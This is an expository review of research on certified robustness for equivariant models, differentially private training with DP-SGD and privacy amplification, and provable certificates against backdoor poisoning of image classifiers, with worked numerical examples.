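t⁻¹•f(t•x′) = t⁻¹•t•f(x′) = f(x′).

If the model is equivariant, the transformation cancels and only robustness under the usual definition remains to be proved. Existing certificates for such models therefore prove more than their papers stated. For example, a graph certificate that counts altered edges also holds for graph edit distance, and using it doesn't require computing that distance.

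### Smoothing that preserves equivariance

Few certificates existed for equivariant models other than graph networks, and Schuchardt and colleagues found none for models with continuous symmetries such as rotation equivariance. Randomized smoothing can provide such certificates, but only if it preserves the symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues show that smoothing an equivariant base model preserves its symmetry if transforming the input transforms the noise distribution around it in the same way, and if the rule that combines the noisy predictions is also equivariant.

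The second condition excludes some common choices, such as taking the median of each coordinate. If a model predicts the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) on three noisy copies of an input, the medians are (0, 0). If the predictions are all rotated by 45 degrees, the medians become (0, 0.71), although the correctly rotated answer is still (0, 0). Schuchardt and colleagues instead use center smoothing, an existing method that returns the center of the smallest ball containing at least half of the predictions. A ball keeps its shape when rotated, so rotating the predictions rotates the returned center in the same way.

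They applied it to DimeNet++, a network that predicts atomic forces, on eight molecular datasets from MD17. The average test errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For changes in atomic position of up to 2 femtometres, measured over the whole molecule, the average proven limit on the change in predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than these errors.

Two femtometres is less than a fifty-thousandth of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond. Schuchardt and colleagues present the result mainly as protection against measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps, rather than against attackers. They also report that the largest certifiable displacement and the corresponding limit on the force change grow roughly in proportion to the noise. If this held at higher noise levels, a proof for displacements a hundred times larger would cover only about 0.002 Å but allow force changes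 well above the model's ordinary error.

For graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues generalized existing certificates so that the user can assign different costs to adding and deleting edges or attributes. On Cora-ML, raising the cost of adding an edge greatly increased the share of predictions certified at a fixed budget, while the cost of deletions made almost no difference. They interpret this as a sign that adding edges is the more effective attack. The noise may account for part of the gap, since it deleted each edge with probability 0.8 but added each missing edge with probability only 0.001.

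### When the assumed symmetry is wrong

All these guarantees depend on knowing the task's symmetries. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when turned upside down, but a model that ignores rotations must give both the same label, and an orbit-based certificate will confirm that the label is stable. Schuchardt and colleagues use this example to warn that a rotation-invariant distance may suit images of cell nuclei but not digits.

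The warning applies to the 2022 experiments, which used rotation-invariant classifiers on MNIST digits. The tests stopped at 10 degrees, but the certified regions included every angle. For a correctly classified 6, the certificate therefore also guarantees that the model misclassifies the 9 produced by rotating it 180 degrees. The mathematics is sound and the certificate describes the model accurately, but under the 2023 definition, nobody should assume full rotation invariance for this task.

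A related problem arises when developers train a model to ignore certain changes instead of building the symmetry into it. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) tested this on minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges that connect all the nodes of a graph with the lowest total weight. Attaching a new piece to a graph by a single edge cannot change which of the original edges belong to the tree. Attaching it by two edges creates a cycle and can change the answer, so Dong and Qin selected cases where it did.

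Before the extra training, a graph transformer wrongly changed its answer in 2.91% of the single-edge cases. Three training methods reduced this to between 0.52% and 2.02%. But they also reduced the share of two-edge cases in which the model reacted to the real change, from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. The model had partly learned to ignore attachments altogether. Accuracy on unaltered graphs and the response to a different kind of answer-changing edit barely changed, so an evaluation limited to those measures would have missed the loss.

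Dong and Qin avoided the trade-off by running the original network separately on each block, a part of the graph that stays connected when any one node is removed. This made the invariance exact and eliminated every observed violation without reducing the response to real changes. The 2023 proof also requires exactness, because the transformation cancels only if the model is fully equivariant. Some models are only almost equivariant, for example because rotating an image blurs its pixels, and Schuchardt and colleagues leave these to future work.

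Some recent research on symmetry and robustness still uses the older definition, a constant prediction within a fixed distance. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) use this definition and find that adding rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to image classifiers makes the classifiers more resistant to standard attacks, without training on attacked images. Their robustness radii are not proven, because the radii rely on an estimated Lipschitz constant. Their most robust design also combines the equivariant layers with ordinary ones, so the network as a whole need not be equivariant and the 2023 shortcut does not apply.

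In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) provide smoothing certificates and test them on predicting the angle of a rotated digit, a task where the output should change as the digit rotates. They improve the certificates by using the gradient of the smoothed model, but they too certify that the prediction stays nearly constant under small changes to the input. Extending their guarantee to all rotations would require a different way of combining predictions, because they average angles as ordinary numbers. The ordinary average of 1° and 359° is 180°, which points in the opposite direction.

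## Privacy from random batches, and its use against backdoors

Schuchardt's privacy papers apply differential privacy to model training. The algorithm is the training procedure, and its output is the set of trained weights.

### How DP-SGD protects a record

Ordinary training repeats one step thousands of times. It takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each (the direction in which to adjust the weights to reduce the error on that example), and moves the weights along the average. The standard private version, differentially private stochastic gradient descent or DP-SGD, changes this step as follows:

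1. Include each record in the batch independently with probability r, the sampling rate.
2. Shorten every gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly that length.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and update the weights with the result.

With the second change, called clipping, one record can move the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. A larger σ hides the shift better but makes the model less accurate.

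Random batches strengthen the guarantee because any given record is absent from most of them. Suppose that a noisy step has privacy parameter ε for the records in its batch. (Gaussian noise also needs a positive δ, but leaving it out keeps the argument short.) Take any set of outcomes, and let q be its probability when a particular record is not in the batch. When the record is in the batch, the probability is at most e^ε q. The record enters with probability r, so the overall probability is at most

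(1 − r)q + r e^ε q = (1 + r(e^ε − 1)) q.

The step therefore has the smaller parameter

ε′ = log(1 + r(e^ε − 1)).

For ε = 1 and r = 0.01, ε′ is about 0.017. A positive δ also shrinks, to rδ. This gain, called amplification by subsampling, depends on an observer not knowing which records were in which batch.

Many teams do not draw an independent batch at every step, because doing so is slow on large datasets and leaves about 37% of the records out of a given pass. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (Schuchardt and Kalinin, 2026) describes a common but problematic workaround in which teams shuffle the data, train on it in that order, and still report the guarantee for independent sampling.

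A training run has thousands of steps, and each reveals a little more about the data. Adding up a single ε and δ from each step overstates the total, so researchers track the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. They often represent it by a "dominating pair", two simple distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the real outputs on any two neighbouring datasets. For one record and one step of DP-SGD, measured in units of C, the first distribution is a normal with mean 0. The second is a mixture of that normal, with weight 1 − r, and the same normal shifted to mean 1, with weight r. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. Losses from separate steps add up, so software can compute the distribution of the total loss and, from it, δ for any ε.

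### Privacy for groups

A privacy guarantee for one record gives limited protection to a family whose members all appear in the data, or to a person who contributed many records. The traditional rule extends the guarantee to K records by replacing ε with Kε and δ with K e^(Kε) δ. The guarantee weakens quickly as K grows. For 16 records and ε = 0.5, the new ε is 8 and δ grows by a factor of about 48,000.

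The rule does not account for how rarely a small random batch contains many members of the same group. In their 2024 paper on subsampling, Schuchardt and colleagues analyse the group and the sampling together, in three steps. For example, a group of two people might each add a record to a dataset, with r = 0.2.

They first split the possible batches by how many of the group's records they contain. For a group of two records, a batch contains neither with probability 0.64, one with probability 0.32 and both with probability 0.04.

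They then couple the three resulting distributions, which means drawing one batch from each jointly so that the batches match as closely as possible. One can draw a batch of other people's records, add one of the group's two records at random, and then add the other. This produces one batch from each distribution, and each batch differs from the next by a single record.

The last step is to bound the worst case. Each added record can move the sum of gradients by at most C, and the change is easiest to detect if both records push in the same direction. In units of C, the three kinds of batch then produce normal distributions with means 0, 1 and 2. A question about a network with millions of weights has become a question about a single number: how well can an observer distinguish

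0.64 · N(0, σ²) + 0.32 · N(1, σ²) + 0.04 · N(2, σ²)

from N(0, σ²)? For larger groups, the weights come from the binomial distribution. If some members add records while others remove theirs, both sides of the comparison become mixtures.

Balle and colleagues' 2018 framework also accounts for the low chance of drawing the group's records, but it uses only the ε and δ values of the underlying step. Its bound compares each shifted distribution with the unshifted one separately and averages the results. This in effect lets the observer choose a different test for each number of drawn records, whereas a real observer doesn't know that number and has to use one test for all cases. The collective certificate for graphs benefited from a similar correction, since it limits the attacker to a single altered graph.

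For a single record, the two analyses give the same result, so the gap had gone unnoticed. Schuchardt and colleagues call their bounds "mechanism-specific" because they also use the type of noise. The bounds are tight, meaning that nobody can prove a stronger guarantee without knowing more about the data or the gradients. However, there is no automatic procedure for choosing how to split the batches, so someone still has to do this for each new sampling scheme.

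The largest reported benefit comes from long training runs. For a group of 16 people, with σ = 5, r = 0.001, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the new analysis allows over 1,000 training steps, compared with fewer than 100 when the traditional kind of group rule is applied to the best guarantee for one person. At this sampling rate, 1,000 steps use each record once on average, so under the older analysis training would have to stop before using a tenth of the data.

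The older rule is fairly accurate for a single step with this much noise and such small batches, but its small excess adds up over many steps. Schuchardt and colleagues also trained a classifier on MNIST digits and found that the additional steps could make it much more accurate at the same level of privacy.

### Other ways to sample

Time series violate the assumption that a record appears in a batch at most once. Forecasting models train on short windows cut from long series, and one sensitive value can appear in many windows, as part of the input in some and part of the correct answer in others. In *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025) calculate the chance that a random window contains the value and derive tight guarantees from it. On road-traffic data, the best model's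 forecast error rose from 0.124 without privacy to 0.157 at ε = 0.5, still well below the 0.251 of a simple seasonal forecast. This guarantee protects one time step of one series, and protecting longer stretches requires more noise.

Many vision models already train on random crops of photographs, and this cropping provides additional privacy because a crop may leave out a face or a licence plate. If only such a patch needs protection, the effective sampling rate is the chance of drawing the image times the chance that the crop touches the patch. Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping*, used this analysis to train networks that label every pixel of a street scene. On the Cityscapes dataset, the overlap between predicted and true regions improved by over 40% on average for one network and over 110% for another,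 compared with the usual analysis at the same ε. They assumed a private patch of 10 by 10 pixels, and the stated guarantee is too strong if the sensitive region is larger.

Schuchardt and Kalinin study matrix mechanisms, which correlate the noise across training steps so that some of it cancels out. They combine these with random allocation, which assigns each record to one random batch and reuses the same batches in every pass over the data. The only earlier method for this combination used random simulation, so its guarantees held only with high probability unless the training procedure sometimes returned no result. Schuchardt and Kalinin replace the simulation with two deterministic calculations. One closely matches the simulated values when ε is above roughly 2 to 4, and the other gives tighter bounds when ε is at most 1.

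Using each record a fixed number of times can also be more private than sampling independently. In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) compare schemes that use each record equally often on average and choose its steps independently of other records. They prove that using every record exactly k times, at randomly chosen steps, is optimal both as the noise approaches zero and as it grows without limit.

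Independent sampling does worse at low noise because some records enter many more batches than average, and the most information leaks about those records. Across more than 60 realistic configurations, using each record a fixed number of times required up to 9.6% less noise than independent sampling. The proof concerns schemes that can assign a record to any k steps, so it does not directly cover the repeated batches that Schuchardt and Kalinin analyse when training makes more than one pass over the data.

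### Certificates against backdoors

In a backdoor attack, someone alters both the training data and the test input. For example, an attacker might add mislabeled training images that contain a small mark, and later put the same mark on a test image. Group privacy already covers the changes to the training data. If changing R records barely affects the distribution of trained models, it also barely affects a majority vote among many such models. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also covers changes to the test input by treating training and prediction as two random mechanisms and combining their privacy profiles.

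The combination is easiest to follow for Deep Partition Aggregation, an existing defence that uses the voting scheme described earlier for poisoned graphs, with one model for each of N partitions of the training data. Picking a partition at random turns the vote into a random mechanism, in which a class's probability is its share of the vote. An attacker who changes R records can affect at most R partitions. With probability R/N, the randomly picked model comes from an affected partition and could predict anything. Otherwise it is unchanged, and only the alteration of the test input matters. If noise on the test input has the profile δ_b(ε), the combined profile is

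δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) δ_b(ε).

Suppose there are two classes, 100 partitions and 10 changed records, and the noise on the test input gives δ_b = 0.05 at ε = 0.3. The combined δ is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. If the winning class has a vote share of 0.9, its share under attack is at least

e^(−0.3) (0.9 − 0.145) ≈ 0.56.

This is above one half, so the prediction is certified against the combined attack.

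With Gaussian noise, the δ_b in the example corresponds to an attacker who shifts the test input by about 0.37 standard deviations of the noise. Using the full profile, including negative values of ε, raises the guaranteed share from 0.56 to about 0.72. It also raises the maximum number of changed records that the proof covers from 18, with ε = 0.3 alone, to 33. The formula matches the one in hierarchical smoothing, with R/N as the probability of the cases in which the proof guarantees nothing.

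Saxena and colleagues also apply the framework to DP-SGD. For each training step, they use the pair of distributions from the 2024 group analysis, treating the records changed by the attacker as the group. Standard privacy software then combines all the steps with the noise on the test input. Lyu and colleagues had connected privacy and smoothing in 2024 using tradeoff functions, which contain the same information as privacy profiles. However, calculations with tradeoff functions are practical only for simple combinations, such as several rounds of Gaussian noise, while privacy profiles also work for mixed procedures.

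### Results and costs

Saxena and colleagues tested both training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. For attacks on the training data alone, their analysis of DP-SGD certified higher accuracy than the earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues. Saxena and colleagues also obtained certificates for combined attacks, including some on MNIST in which the attacker alters training images by a limited amount instead of adding or removing them.

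The settings were σ = 3 and batches of 128, a sampling rate r of 0.00256 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Saxena and colleagues observe that at such settings, a step behaves much like one without sampling but with noise σ/r, here about 1,170. By this approximation, after eight passes over the data, a prediction with a 90% vote share withstands about 26 added or removed images, if the test image is unaltered. Splitting the data into 100 parts and training a model on each would withstand 39 at the same vote share, but each model would train on only 500 images, which makes a 90% share harder to reach.

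The 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues had to be corrected for the comparison because an error made its certificates too optimistic. They had assumed that R changed records could together move the sum of gradients no further than one record can, but R records can move it up to R times as far.

Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected but pessimistic bound, which allows for the same shift whether a batch contains one changed record or all of them. For 10 changed records at the CIFAR-10 sampling rate, about 2.5% of batches contain at least one, and almost all of those contain exactly one. The 2024 analysis accounts for the number of changed records in a batch, so it gives a stronger guarantee.

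The main drawback is that estimating the vote shares with DP-SGD requires training many models, although this can be done in advance and in parallel. The number of models also limits the certificate. Even if 100 models all agreed, the lower bound on the vote share at 99.9% confidence would be only 0.933, which by the approximation above caps the guarantee at about 31 changed images.

The computation also grows with the size of the attack, because R changes can be any mix of additions and removals, so the proof must cover all R + 1 combinations. Saxena and colleagues consider this manageable for moderate R. They acknowledge that the guarantees can reduce accuracy, and hope that better training methods will narrow the accuracy gap.
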